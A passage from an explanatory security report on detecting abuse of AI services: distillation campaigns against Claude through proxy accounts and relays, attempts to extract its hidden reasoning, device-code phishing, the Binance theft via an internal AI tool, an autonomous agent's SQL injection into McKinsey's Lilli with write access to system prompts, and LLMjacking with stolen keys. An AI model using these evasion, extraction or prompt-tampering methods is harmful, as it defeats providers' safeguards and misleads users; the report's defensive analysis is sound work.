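Alibaba had two main pools of accounts. The first had nearly 5,000 accounts, which used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from home internet connections. When Anthropic banned this pool, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because developers often use the same proxy services. A shared payment card may therefore identify a reseller without showing whose requests each account carries.

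Anthropic's count for Alibaba had grown quickly. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* says that Anthropic reported 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, in a letter to two US senators dated 10 June. That is about 640,000 a day. If both counts are complete, Alibaba sent at least 122 million exchanges in the eight weeks after 5 June, or about 2.2 million a day. Either the daily rate more than tripled, or Anthropic later identified traffic it had missed. If it had missed traffic, that would mean a provider can find a very large campaign and still undercount it badly.

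The load per account varied even more than the totals. The table gives the average for four campaigns, assuming each campaign's load was spread evenly across its accounts. The last row covers requests that Moonshot forwarded from its own customers. The row for Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) counts only exchanges that passed through one of the company's programs.

| Campaign | Requests | Accounts | Requests per account per day |
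|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, busiest day | Nearly 3 million | More than 3,500 | About 860 |
| Zhipu, ten days | 770,609 | 273 | About 280 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot, ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |

An alarm at 200 requests a day would catch typical accounts in the first two campaigns but miss those in the other two. An office worker using a chatbot could easily send more than six requests a day. The same alarm would also go off for honest developers, because a coding agent can send hundreds of requests while working on one task.

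Some campaigns begin with a test of which extraction methods work. One developer sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, trying a different way in each to obtain the hidden reasoning it writes before answering. Anthropic withholds this reasoning from customers because it is so useful for training a copy of the model. Most attempts failed, and the developer built a larger campaign on the ones that worked. A burst of failed attempts could therefore be an early sign of a campaign, much like the refused model calls that Splunk's and Elastic's rules count.

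Good defences may also push a campaign to other models. Zhipu tried to copy Claude Fable's cybersecurity skills, gave up when Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, and turned to an older Claude model and a competitor's best model. The switch would look like the end of the attack in Fable's logs.

### Requests from real users

Moonshot sells access to its own model, Kimi. Anthropic found that Moonshot was silently forwarding some customers' requests to Claude, returning Claude's answers, and saving at least some of the exchanges to train Kimi. DeepSeek did much the same with selected users of coding tools. Xiaomi apparently answered customers with its own model, but saved their sessions and later ran them through Claude. Most of that traffic started near the end of a free trial of Xiaomi's model, and Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered the trial partly to collect material.

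Forwarding undermines content-based detection, because ordinary users wrote the questions. It is the relay that Khilar's theory had identified as the hardest case.

Forwarding also gives the developer a daily supply of natural questions, which Khilar's simulated attackers struggled to write. Some of these questions may not be very useful, since Khilar's campaign built from real users' messages taught the student model little maths. Long coding sessions could be more useful, which might be why DeepSeek chose users of coding tools.

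Some clues remain that don't depend on the wording of any one request. An account might contain conversations in several languages about unrelated businesses, although a careful relay operator could avoid this by keeping each customer on one account. Moonshot and DeepSeek also sent requests to recover Claude's hidden reasoning from the saved exchanges, and no customer would have written those requests.

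The provider has even less evidence when a developer buys finished transcripts. SenseTime bought some of its training data from vendors, who got it from apps and routing services that had recorded their users' exchanges with Claude. Anthropic's logs would show only the original users, not the sale.

According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company with no obvious connection to MiniMax. The reseller offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, so Anthropic concludes that MiniMax created it to collect training data. That may be right, but a reseller interested only in profit might also specialise in models its customers can't buy directly.

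Inspecting forwarded requests to find relays intrudes on privacy, because the provider will inevitably examine the conversations of people who aren't its customers. For example, DeepSeek forwarded requests from an IT worker that contained live passwords for a Russian government database, and Anthropic's investigators could describe those requests in the report. The worker had probably never agreed to let Anthropic process that data.

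### Google's report and the September advisory

Anthropic has published the most detail, but other providers report similar campaigns. OpenAI said in January 2025 that DeepSeek might have used its data without permission. In February 2026, Google described an attack of 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to the security and law publication Lawfare.

Google's figure is far smaller than Alibaba's 151 million, but it equals about 61 weeks of the campaigns that Khilar simulated. In those simulations, a small model learned a good deal from 3,000 questions. Anthropic's research also found large gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. The number of queries is therefore a poor measure of how much the attacker learned.

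On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI published advisory AA26-251A, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of text tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. Of the six companies, all but StepFun also appear in Anthropic's September report, which includes Xiaomi and SenseTime as well.

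The agencies describe campaigns that run like a commercial service, in which a central system sends requests through the providers' own APIs, cloud platforms and resellers, and switches routes when a provider blocks one. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that software removes identifying metadata from the requests and chooses routes partly by price.

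Subscriptions also matter because of their price. A subscription costs a fixed amount each month and suits one person's use, whereas the API charges for every token. A company that buys premium subscriptions in bulk and shares them among its developers can get the same answers for less.

The table lists indicators from the advisory, as reported in Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) and The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. It also lists some innocent causes that an analyst would have to rule out.

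| Indicator | Why it is suspicious | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Use around the clock, with no idle periods | A program or a large team is sharing the account | A coding agent left running overnight |
| One account used from many addresses | Resellers spread traffic over proxies | Travel, or a company VPN |
| A new subscription at maximum use almost at once | Someone bought it for a campaign | A developer starting a large project |
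| An odd ratio of subscription to API use | Subscriptions are doing work that businesses usually buy through the API | A heavy user on a fixed-price plan |
| Many accounts acting together | A central system is dividing the work | One company running a job from several accounts |
| Sudden changes in identifying metadata | A relay has begun to remove or rewrite it | A software update |

These indicators overlap. A programmer who buys a subscription on Monday and leaves several coding agents running all week could set off the first, third and fourth, so those three alarms would be much weaker evidence than three independent signals. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) similarly notes that the normal work of large businesses can produce some of the same patterns.

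Coordination among accounts is probably the most useful signal in the table, because it can reveal a campaign even when each account sends only six requests a day. It is also the hardest to check because the provider has to compare every account with many others.

### Sharing evidence between providers

The agencies want model developers, cloud platforms and resellers to compare what they see. If a campaign splits its requests among Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, each provider sees only part of it. Help Net Security lists internet addresses, domains, third-party services, query volumes and timing patterns among the details worth sharing.

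Sharing information between providers could help most with finding the first few accounts. If Google links 200 accounts to one payment service and a set of addresses, Anthropic can search its own records for the same details and then look for accounts that behave like the matches. In February, Anthropic had already used information from industry partners who saw the same actors on their own platforms.

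Music Business Worldwide, citing Bloomberg, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to share information about distillation attempts. But Anthropic thinks antitrust rules make it harder for competitors to share this information, and has asked Congress to help. SecureWorld notes that the advisory doesn't specify who should organise wider sharing or what legal protection the companies would have.

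Shared lists can spread mistakes as well as evidence. If one provider wrongly labels a university's address as part of a proxy network, several others might restrict the university's researchers at the same time. Proxy services make such mistakes more likely because campaign traffic and ordinary customers' requests may come from the same accounts and addresses.

### Silently giving suspects worse answers

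The most disputed recommendation is to alter the answers that suspects receive without telling them. According to Help Net Security, a provider could limit the depth of reasoning in its answers, reach correct answers in different ways, vary the style inconsistently, or switch the suspect to a weaker model. The agencies also suggest adding controlled noise to the outputs, which can make every answer less accurate. SecureWorld explains that the change is kept secret because suspects who knew about it would move to another route.

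This resembles Caliber, the defence that adds noise for suspected accounts, and has the same weakness. The Next Web objects that every customer flagged by mistake gets worse answers and has no way to know. SecureWorld adds that honest heavy users may now wonder whether their provider has downgraded them.

Giving worse answers to suspected accounts can affect many honest customers when few accounts belong to campaigns. For example, a provider might have 1,000,000 accounts, 5,000 of which belong to campaigns, and a detector that flags 90% of campaign accounts and 1% of honest ones. The provider would give worse answers to 4,500 campaign accounts and 9,950 honest ones, so more than two thirds of the affected accounts would be honest.

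The advisory proposes that providers tell AI safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes, but this would protect only the researchers a provider knows about. A student could still publish a wrong score after running a maths benchmark from an ordinary account, the kind of use that often set off Khilar's monitor.

The people targeted by the change are the most likely to notice it, since the agencies report that the campaigns include sophisticated quality checks to detect such countermeasures. A small business has no comparable system and might just conclude that the model isn't very good. When the suspect is a relay such as Moonshot's, its customers also receive any worse answers that get past its checks.

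Anthropic describes two methods that don't depend on secrecy. Claude gives users a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, which makes all transcripts less useful for training. Owners of accounts that show signs of abuse may also have to verify their identity or lose access. An identity check inconveniences honest customers, but they know about it and can respond. Neither method would stop an attacker who only wants final answers and can supply convincing false documents.

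### Counts without error rates

Only providers can compare the prompts, payments, addresses and timing of every account. A researcher with a public collection of chats usually has only the prompts and a rough idea of who sent them. Several kinds of evidence agree in Anthropic's cases, and more than one provider has reported campaigns, so large-scale copying very likely took place.

The reports give much less information about how well the monitoring works. Neither of Anthropic's accounts includes a false-positive rate for its distillation detectors, the number of honest customers who lost access by mistake, or the campaigns' share of Claude's traffic. That share strongly affected detection in the experiments. It is much easier to catch 3 million exchanges out of 30 million a day than out of 3 billion.

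Anthropic's totals include only the campaigns it detected, which may be unusually large or careless, like the one whose metadata pointed to senior staff. A patient attacker who hid a few extra questions in normal-looking traffic, as in Khilar's theory, might never appear in them. Better detection can also raise the count, so the jump from 16 million exchanges in February to 151 million from one company by July doesn't measure how fast copying grew.

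The figures count exchanges, and outsiders can't check how many of these ended up in a training set or how much a model gained from them. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the answer. It competes with the companies it accuses, and its June letter asked Congress to penalise Chinese developers responsible for distillation. This is a reason to want someone independent to examine the attributions, though not to dismiss the detailed evidence from Anthropic's logs.

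The government's advisory only partly fills that role. It covers models from four American companies and goes into more detail than Anthropic about what each Chinese company wanted. But the providers seem to be the source of some of its evidence, including MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours and the proxy networks with tens of thousands of accounts.

The advisory also has a dating error. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but those two models came out in August and September 2025, after that period and well after R1's release. If DeepSeek used them for later versions of V3, which is possible, the advisory's dates are wrong. The error is a reason for caution about the advisory's model-by-model claims, but it doesn't undermine the whole document.

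### Responses from the companies and from China

The Next Web reported that none of the six companies named in the advisory answered requests for comment. Alibaba had also not replied to a request for comment on the June letter from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times when the paper published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026). The article quotes Tian Feng, who called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" behind American companies. Tian formerly headed a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused of distillation three months later.

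The Chinese government rejects the charges. In April, the White House accused foreign companies of industrial-scale distillation in a memo covered by Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). PC Gamer reports that China's embassy called the claim "pure slander". After the September advisory, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed China's progress to self-reliance, according to Associated Press (2026).

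The Ministry of Commerce has given the fullest reply, in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), a July statement made after the US threatened sanctions. It argued that the accusers ignore how soon Chinese models appear after American ones. A short gap is weak evidence against copying, since MiniMax redirected its traffic to a new Claude model within a day. The ministry also pointed to years of basic research by Chinese companies, which may well explain much of their progress, but the companies could also have copied American models.

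In *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), the ministry said the charges had no factual or legal basis. It called distillation a neutral and common technique, and said American companies' own reports disclose extensive distillation of Chinese models. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* also notes that distillation is common in the industry, and that authors and artists are suing American developers over their own training data.

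The comparison with Chinese models is incomplete because the ministry refers to open-source models that their developers offer to companies everywhere. Anthropic complained about fraudulent accounts and forwarded customer data, and the ministry addressed neither in its two statements. In September, it did call American companies' geographic restrictions, which the accounts were evading, unfair and an abuse of their market position. That objection concerns who should be allowed to use Claude and doesn't address the evidence from the logs.

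## Incident reports on phishing, password guessing and data theft

The distillation campaigns mostly used accounts that the attackers had opened for the purpose. Other attackers take over other people's accounts. The best evidence of a takeover is usually in the identity logs, which show logins alongside any later changes to the account.

Much of what the public knows about break-ins comes from incident reports, which are an unrepresentative sample. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 break-ins are large, and that half of the large ones become public, compared with 1% of the rest. About ten large and ten small cases would be public, so large break-ins would make up half the reports but only 2% of the break-ins. Attacks that nobody noticed would be missing from the reports. The victim often writes the account, and has reasons to leave out embarrassing details.

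### Three patterns of password guessing

Brute force on a single account, password spraying and credential stuffing spread their failed logins differently.

| Attack | Failures per account | Failures per address | Times each wrong password appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force on one account | Very many, on one account | Many | Usually once |
| Password spraying | One or two, on many accounts | Many | About once per account |
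| Credential stuffing | One or two, on many accounts | Many | Usually once |

The middle column applies only if the attacker works from one address. The last column is hard to use because logs don't normally contain passwords, and shouldn't. A login service can instead briefly store a hash of each wrong password and count repeats.

Suppose the example company raises an alarm when an account has five failed logins within ten minutes. One morning its log contains these entries:

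| Time | Account | Address | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00:04 | Adams | Outside address A | Wrong password |
| 09:00:31 | Baker | Outside address A | Wrong password |
| 09:00:58 | Chen | Outside address A | Wrong password |
| 09:01:10 | Dietz | Office | Wrong password |
| 09:01:22 | Dietz | Office | Wrong password |
| 09:01:27 | Evans | Outside address A | Wrong password |
| 09:01:41 | Dietz | Office | Success |
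| 09:01:55 | Farah | Outside address A | Wrong password |
| 09:02:24 | Gomez | Outside address A | Success |

No account reaches five failures. The highest count is two, for Dietz, who mistyped a password. But if the company counts how many different accounts have failed logins from each address, address A reaches five at 09:01:55, 29 seconds before the attacker gets into Gomez's account. An automatic block would have been fast enough to prevent that, but a person reading the alarm would probably have been too slow.

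The per-address count also produces false alarms. Hundreds of employees may share one office address, and many of them will mistype their new passwords on the morning after a compulsory change, so the company would need a higher limit for its own offices.

An attacker who uses a new address for every attempt keeps both counts at one. If the company has 400 employees and normally sees 20 failures an hour, 400 extra failures in one hour would still stand out. Spread over a week, they would add only between two and three an hour, and only the count of repeated passwords would stand out much. The attacker loses little by going slowly, because people choose similar passwords. If each of the 400 employees has an independent 1% chance of using the sprayed password, trying it once on every account has a 98% chance of finding at least one working login.

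### Why thieves steal API keys instead of guessing them

Nobody chooses an API key, so there is no common one to try. A key made of 32 random letters and digits has 62³² possible values, or about 2.3 × 10⁵⁷. Suppose a provider has issued a million working keys and an attacker tries a billion guesses a second, far more than a gateway would answer. The average time to the first success is:

62³² / (10⁶ × 10⁹) ≈ 2.3 × 10⁴² seconds

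Guessing a key would take about 7 × 10³⁴ years, so a stranger with a working key has almost certainly found or stolen it. Anthropic describes one criminal who downloaded 1.8 million Android apps, unpacked them and searched the code for keys that developers had left inside.

A burst of rejected keys in a gateway log is more likely to come from a thief testing an old list of keys, or from a customer's program using an expired key, than from guessing. The theft of a key often doesn't appear in the provider's log, because it happens in a public app or on a developer's laptop. The provider's first evidence may be a successful call from an unfamiliar address, for example when a thief starts running models at the victim's expense.

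### Phishing that ends in a normal login

Phishing often produces no failed logins, even when a company uses multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as approving a prompt on the user's phone. The second step stops a thief who has only the password, but attackers have found ways to get the victim to complete it for them.

Microsoft's *Breaking the code* (2026) describes a phishing campaign in which the attackers' server relayed everything between the victim and the real login service, and captured the access token issued at the end. The log of such a login shows the right password and an approved second factor. The only odd detail may be the IP address, which is the relay's instead of the victim's.

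Device-code phishing doesn't even need a fake login page. Microsoft provides device-code login for printers, televisions and command-line programs, which can't easily display a login page of their own. Taiwo and Dubree (2026), in *The New Hotness in Phishing*, explain how attackers misuse it:

1. The attacker's program asks Microsoft for a code, posing as a familiar app such as Office. The code is valid for about 15 minutes.
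2. The attacker sends the victim a pretext, such as a shared document, with instructions to enter the code on Microsoft's real device-login page.
3. The victim enters it and logs in as usual, including the second factor.
4. The attacker's program, which has been asking every few seconds whether the login is complete, receives an access token and a refresh token.

The access token lasts about an hour. The refresh token can be used to get new access tokens, by default for up to 90 days, and each use can extend that period. It can also give access to other Microsoft services, so a login to one app may let the attacker reach the victim's mail and shared files. Changing the password doesn't cancel the refresh token, so the company has to revoke it separately, a step Taiwo and Dubree say responders often miss.

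This attack leaves one clear sign, a sign-in record that shows the protocol as device code. Few organisations use device codes much, so Taiwo and Dubree recommend listing every such login and blocking the method for anyone who doesn't need it. To make the list, a company needs the right licence and must already be saving its sign-in logs.

They also publish two detection rules that look for a second event. One alerts when a user logs in to the same Microsoft app by device code from at least three addresses within 15 minutes. That threshold seems too high for the basic attack, which may involve only two addresses, the victim's and the attacker's. The other alerts when someone changes a mailbox rule within an hour of a device-code login. Thieves use mailbox rules to forward messages or hide replies from the account's owner.

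An attacker can avoid the second rule by waiting. Help Net Security's *AI-enabled device code phishing campaign exploits OAuth flow for account takeover* reports that Microsoft's researchers found some attackers registered a new device within ten minutes, while others waited several hours before creating mail rules or copying mail.

### What an account thief does next

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a Russian-speaking espionage group that used device-code phishing against diplomats and government staff with Microsoft 365 accounts. Anthropic considers its findings consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian hacking operation. After the group gained access, its software registered its own devices with the victim's organisation and renewed stolen access tokens on a schedule. The group took mail from at least eight organisations, including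 a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute, sometimes by exporting mailboxes in bulk.

Antivirus alarms would have been unreliable against this group, because its AI agents checked whether security products recognised its malware and rebuilt it until they didn't. Rebuilding malware doesn't remove a device-code login or a newly registered device from the identity logs, so the attack should have appeared there. Anthropic watched the group through its use of Claude and doesn't describe the victims' logs, so it isn't known whether those records exposed the attack.

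The table lists signs to look for after a suspicious login.

| Sign | Where it appears | Use to the thief | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| New device or login method | Identity log | Access that can survive a password change | A new phone |
| New app permission | Identity log | An app that can read mail without another login | Connecting a calendar tool |
| Device-code login from an unfamiliar network | Identity log | Access and refresh tokens | A developer using a command-line program while travelling |
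| New mail rule | Mail log | Forwarded messages or hidden replies | Sorting newsletters |
| Bulk downloads | Mail and file logs | The data itself | Moving to a new laptop |

Attackers also search the staff directory to learn who has access to what, according to Microsoft. These searches are harder to spot because ordinary software routinely looks people up too.

Each of these signs is weak evidence on its own, but some pairs rarely occur together. If each employee creates a mail rule on 1% of working days and uses a device code on 0.1%, one of 400 employees would do both on the same day about once a year by chance. The real rate would be somewhat higher, because setting up a new computer can involve both.

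Some attackers use stolen access tokens to get into accounts without logging in. Anthropic found that a criminal who had broken into a software supplier took about 34 hours to copy more than 2,100 sets of Microsoft access tokens, belonging to over 40 companies, from the supplier's stored sessions. Using these tokens would not produce a failed or unusual login, but the companies could have looked for familiar sessions that suddenly continued from new addresses.

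### OpenAI's users and the Mixpanel breach

Suppliers also hold information that makes phishing more convincing. In November 2025, attackers stole such information from Mixpanel, which analysed visits to the website where developers manage their OpenAI accounts. SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users' account data* (2025) reports that Mixpanel detected the intrusion on 8 November and traced it to a phishing text message.

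OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) dates the data theft to 9 November. Mixpanel told OpenAI that it was investigating, and on 25 November it shared the affected data. OpenAI published a warning the next day, at least 17 days after the attackers took the data.

The data included names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details and user or organisation identifiers. It did not include passwords, API keys or chats, so OpenAI did not recommend changing keys, but it did warn of phishing. A message asking a developer to confirm an API key would be more believable if it quoted the company's real account identifier. In December, OpenAI clarified that the breach also affected a limited number of ChatGPT users, some of whom had only submitted a help request.

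Only Mixpanel's records could have shown the export, because it happened on Mixpanel's systems. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of effects outside those systems, but a phishing message sent to a developer's work address wouldn't appear in OpenAI's logs. The developer's employer would have to find it in its own mail log. An email address created only for the OpenAI account would act as a canary, since any message from a stranger would point to a leak.

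### Nine days inside Binance

The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October 2026 began months earlier with deception. The timeline below comes from Binance's initial report, as covered in The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026), Gândul's *Culisele jafului cripto de 6,3 miliarde $* (2026) and IBTimes UK's *Binance Hackers Used Fake Job Interview and Malicious Ad* (2026).

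| Time | Event | Record that showed it, or might have |
|---|---|---|
| June | An engineer on the wallet team installs a tampered copy of Homebrew, a tool for installing software | Security staff noticed an anomaly |
| September | A second engineer runs a "coding assignment" from a sham job interview | Outgoing traffic to the attackers' server |
| 20 October | The attackers use an internal AI tool to reach two more engineers' computers | The tool's call log |
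| 29 October, 17:15 to 19:56 | They use stolen credentials to run a malicious program on Binance's servers | The log of software deployments |
| 29 October, 20:05 to 20:09 UTC | They move 233 million units of the currency XRP out of five wallets | An alert on large transfers, raised after they had begun |
| 29 October, 23:56 UTC | The last unauthorised transfer | Binance was already responding |

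Binance caught the first intrusion, replaced the computer and changed the credentials on it, but the attackers had already learned what the engineer did and who else worked on the wallets.

In September, the security software on the second engineer's computer missed the malware, which was new. According to ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages*, the malware replaced part of a genuine development tool and opened a connection to the attackers' server. A monitor that flags connections to new servers might have detected this one, although developers' computers often make such connections.

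The step on 20 October is the most relevant to AI systems and the least well explained. ITPro says the attackers exploited a flaw in the AI tool, but Mynavi News' *Binance、約1兆円規模の暗号資産被害の手口を公表* (2026) points out that Binance hasn't said which function they abused. The cause could have been a flaw, a hidden instruction or a tool with more permissions than its user needed. In any of these cases, a log of the tool's calls and their arguments would be the obvious place to look, but common software leaves the arguments out by default.

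An alarm on that step would have given Binance nine days' warning. If the deployment times are also in UTC, an alarm at 17:15 on the day of the theft would have given it almost three hours, and one at 19:56 only nine minutes. The alert that did go off was for money that was already leaving. Suspending withdrawals didn't stop the rest of the theft, because the attackers had given their own program permission to move funds directly on the Ethereum blockchain. Mynavi News reports that Binance cancelled that permission at 00:10 UTC on 30 October. Binance froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion of the roughly $6.3 billion stolen.

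Binance also says it detected and prevented 57 suspected North Korean attacks in 2026. If this theft were the only miss, the detection rate would be 98%, but Binance can't count attacks it hasn't discovered. The FBI attributes the theft to North Korea, which denies responsibility.

Sham interviews also help attackers by discouraging employees from reporting them, according to Ori Segal, head of the security company Cybore, in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. An employee who becomes suspicious of the coding assignment can't report it without admitting they were looking for another job. Segal doesn't claim that this caused any delay at Binance. He suggests that employers promise in advance not to punish people who report such a mistake. This costs much less than most monitoring and might alert the employer to an attack that doesn't show up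 in the logs.

### Two hours to McKinsey's database

Lilli is the consulting firm McKinsey's internal AI platform, which tens of thousands of staff use to chat with a model and search the firm's documents. On 28 February 2026, the security company CodeWall attacked it with an autonomous AI agent. The agent had no login, and no human directed it. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the agent gained read and write access to the whole production database within two hours.

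The agent used SQL injection, an old technique in which text sent to a website runs as part of a database command. It found public documentation for more than 200 endpoints (the addresses to which programs send requests), 22 of which required no login. One of those 22 stored users' searches. The software handled the search text safely but copied the names of the data fields directly into the database command. The agent put its own text in the field names, read the database's error message, adjusted the text and tried again. After 15 rounds, the database returned real data.

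Those rounds should have been recognisable in the logs as repeated database errors from one endpoint, caused by field names the software never uses. The gateway log would have shown the same address reading the documentation and then calling endpoints without an account. CodeWall's timeline mentions no alarm, only its own email to McKinsey on 1 March. McKinsey closed the open endpoints the next day.

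CodeWall and McKinsey disagree about how serious the exposure was. CodeWall, which sells this kind of testing, lists 46.5 million chat messages and 728,000 files. McKinsey replied that an outside forensic firm had found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party accessed client data, according to The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours*. In an independent analysis, *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's*, Kiledjian (2026) finds the flaw credible but the claimed scope not fully proven. D'Angelo notes in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure* that CodeWall did not publish the exact text its agent sent, so outsiders can't repeat the test.

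Both accounts could be true. A query can count 46.5 million messages without retrieving any of them, and CodeWall says it looked at no more than it needed to confirm the flaws. Logs of response sizes would help show whether the messages were downloaded. A count takes a few bytes, whereas 46.5 million messages of 1 kilobyte each come to about 46 gigabytes. If McKinsey didn't keep such logs, finding no evidence of access would mean much less.

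The agent could also have changed Lilli's system prompts, which were in the same database. An attacker could have used this to make the model give bad advice to every consultant or drop its safety rules. A database with audit logging turned on records the command that changes a prompt, although CodeWall says such a change "leaves no log trail". A company without such a log can keep a copy of the approved prompt elsewhere and compare the live prompt with it every few minutes.

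## Incident reports on stolen keys used to run AI models

LLMjacking lets a thief profit from a stolen cloud key without touching the victim's files, often by selling access to others. Security companies have published several cases in enough detail to trace the thief's actions in the cloud log.

### The first published case

The security company Sysdig coined the term "LLMjacking" in May 2024. *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) describes thieves who broke into a system running a version of the website framework Laravel that had a known flaw. They stole cloud credentials from the system and used them to try to run Anthropic's Claude on Bedrock.

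Brucato found the program behind the thieves' requests. It was part of a larger script that could test stolen credentials on ten AI services, including Bedrock, Microsoft's Azure, OpenAI and Mistral. At this stage the thieves only wanted to know what each credential could do and what its quotas were, so they sent no real prompts.

The script also referred to OAI Reverse Proxy, an open-source program that manages a pool of AI accounts. Users send their prompts to the proxy, which forwards them with one of its keys, so users never see the keys. Some calls in the attack had a user agent that matched this program. Brucato concluded that the thieves meant to sell access. That is plausible, but Sysdig didn't observe a sale, and people sharing stolen access among friends could use the same proxy.

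### Reading the log of the intrusion

The thieves tested the key with a deliberately invalid request, asking Claude for an answer of at most −1 text tokens. CloudTrail recorded the call. The table explains the most useful fields.

| Field | Value | What an analyst can learn |
|---|---|---|
| type (of identity) | IAMUser | The call used a named user's credentials, not a temporary role |
| eventName | InvokeModel | Someone tried to run a model |
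| awsRegion | us-east-1 | The region, one of seven that offered Bedrock at the time |
| sourceIPAddress | 83.7.139.184 | An address to compare with the key's usual ones |
| userAgent | Boto3, on Windows | A common AWS library, but odd if the company's servers run Linux |
| modelId | anthropic.claude-v2 | The model the thieves wanted |
| errorCode | ValidationException | The request contained an invalid value |
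| errorMessage | max_tokens_to_sample: range: 1..1,000,000 | The invalid value was the length limit |

The thieves learned from the ValidationException error that the key had access to Claude and that the model was switched on. If the key had lacked permission, AWS would have returned AccessDenied. Claude never produced an answer, so the test probably cost nothing and wouldn't have shown up in the bill.

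The thieves also called GetModelInvocationLoggingConfiguration, which returns the settings for prompt logging and so shows whether the victim will be able to read the prompts. OAI Reverse Proxy's developers say the software won't use an AWS key that has logging enabled, and give "privacy" as the reason. The call is a useful sign of a stolen key because a chatbot doesn't need to check its own logging settings, though administrators and audit software do.

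After these two checks, a thief can send ordinary requests. These requests succeed, so they leave no error code. CloudTrail records which model was called but not the prompt. Red Sky Alliance's *LLMjacking*, which republishes a case from the security company Fortinet, calls such requests indistinguishable from legitimate use at the API level. The command and the permission are the same, but the IP address and the calling program may still differ. The example company's chatbot makes all its model calls from one server, so a call with its key from anywhere else would justify an immediate alarm.

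Sysdig published a detection rule for the first check. It matches any InvokeModel call that ends in a ValidationException. A programmer who mistypes a setting will also trigger it, perhaps thousands of times if the mistake reaches a busy application. One such error followed by an attempt to read the logging settings is much more suspicious. The rule complements Elastic's rule for long-term keys, which requires a successful model call and so does not detect this check.

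Thieves have since found a way to test stolen keys that is harder to detect. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills of up to $1 million* (2026) describes a group that collected keys from public code on GitHub and tried each one with a tiny valid request. These requests produce no error for Sysdig's rule to match, and their volume is too small to trigger a usage alarm.

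### Thieves who change the account's settings

In the first case, the thieves used models that were already enabled. Four months later, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) reported that thieves were enabling models themselves with the PutFoundationModelEntitlement command. Some no longer avoided accounts with prompt logging and instead deleted the logging settings.

Thieves also adopted new commands quickly. Sysdig saw them using Converse within 30 days of its introduction. Sysdig's rule from May looks only for InvokeModel, so it would have missed those calls.

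In the Fortinet case, thieves with a leaked long-term key that had full administrator rights created a new user, subscribed to models through AWS's online marketplace and began running them. The subscription appears in the log as CreateAgreementRequest and AcceptAgreementRequest, so an operator who watched only for the activation command from 2024 would have missed it.

Wiz's *A new type of long-lived key on AWS* reports that Bedrock's own API keys appeared in public GitHub repositories within two weeks of the keys' launch.

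### Eight minutes to administrator access

The fastest well-documented case took place on 28 November 2025. *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) traces it to AWS keys that a company had left in public storage folders, alongside documents for a retrieval system like the example company's. The intruder had been searching for folder names typical of AI tools, and these folders had such names.

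The keys belonged to a user who could view most of the account but had only limited access to Bedrock. That user could, however, change the code of programs in Lambda, AWS's service for running small programs on demand. The intruder went from there to full control as follows:

1. The intruder listed the account's stored passwords, files, servers, databases and AI models.
2. Attempts to take on roles with names such as "sysadmin" and "netadmin" failed.
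3. The intruder replaced the code of an existing Lambda program, which ran with administrator rights.
4. The first version targeted a user called adminGH, who turned out not to be an administrator.
5. The third version created new keys for a real administrator and returned them in the program's output.

Eight minutes passed between the theft of the first keys and the successful run of the Lambda program. Elastic's rule for long-term keys searches the log every ten minutes, so the whole sequence could fit between two searches.

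The intruder then used 19 identities, by Brucato and Clark's count. Five were users and 14 were sessions of six roles, so an analyst would have had 11 names to follow. A tool also changed the intruder's IP address with every request. This defeats a rule that groups calls by address, but it can make a key normally used from one server more conspicuous.

The move to Bedrock looked much like the 2024 case. The intruder checked that prompt logging was off and then ran nine models, including Claude, Llama and DeepSeek. Brucato and Clark recommend treating calls to a model that nobody in the account normally uses as a warning sign. The intruder also rented a server with eight graphics processors at $32.77 an hour but shut it down after five minutes, so it cost under $3.

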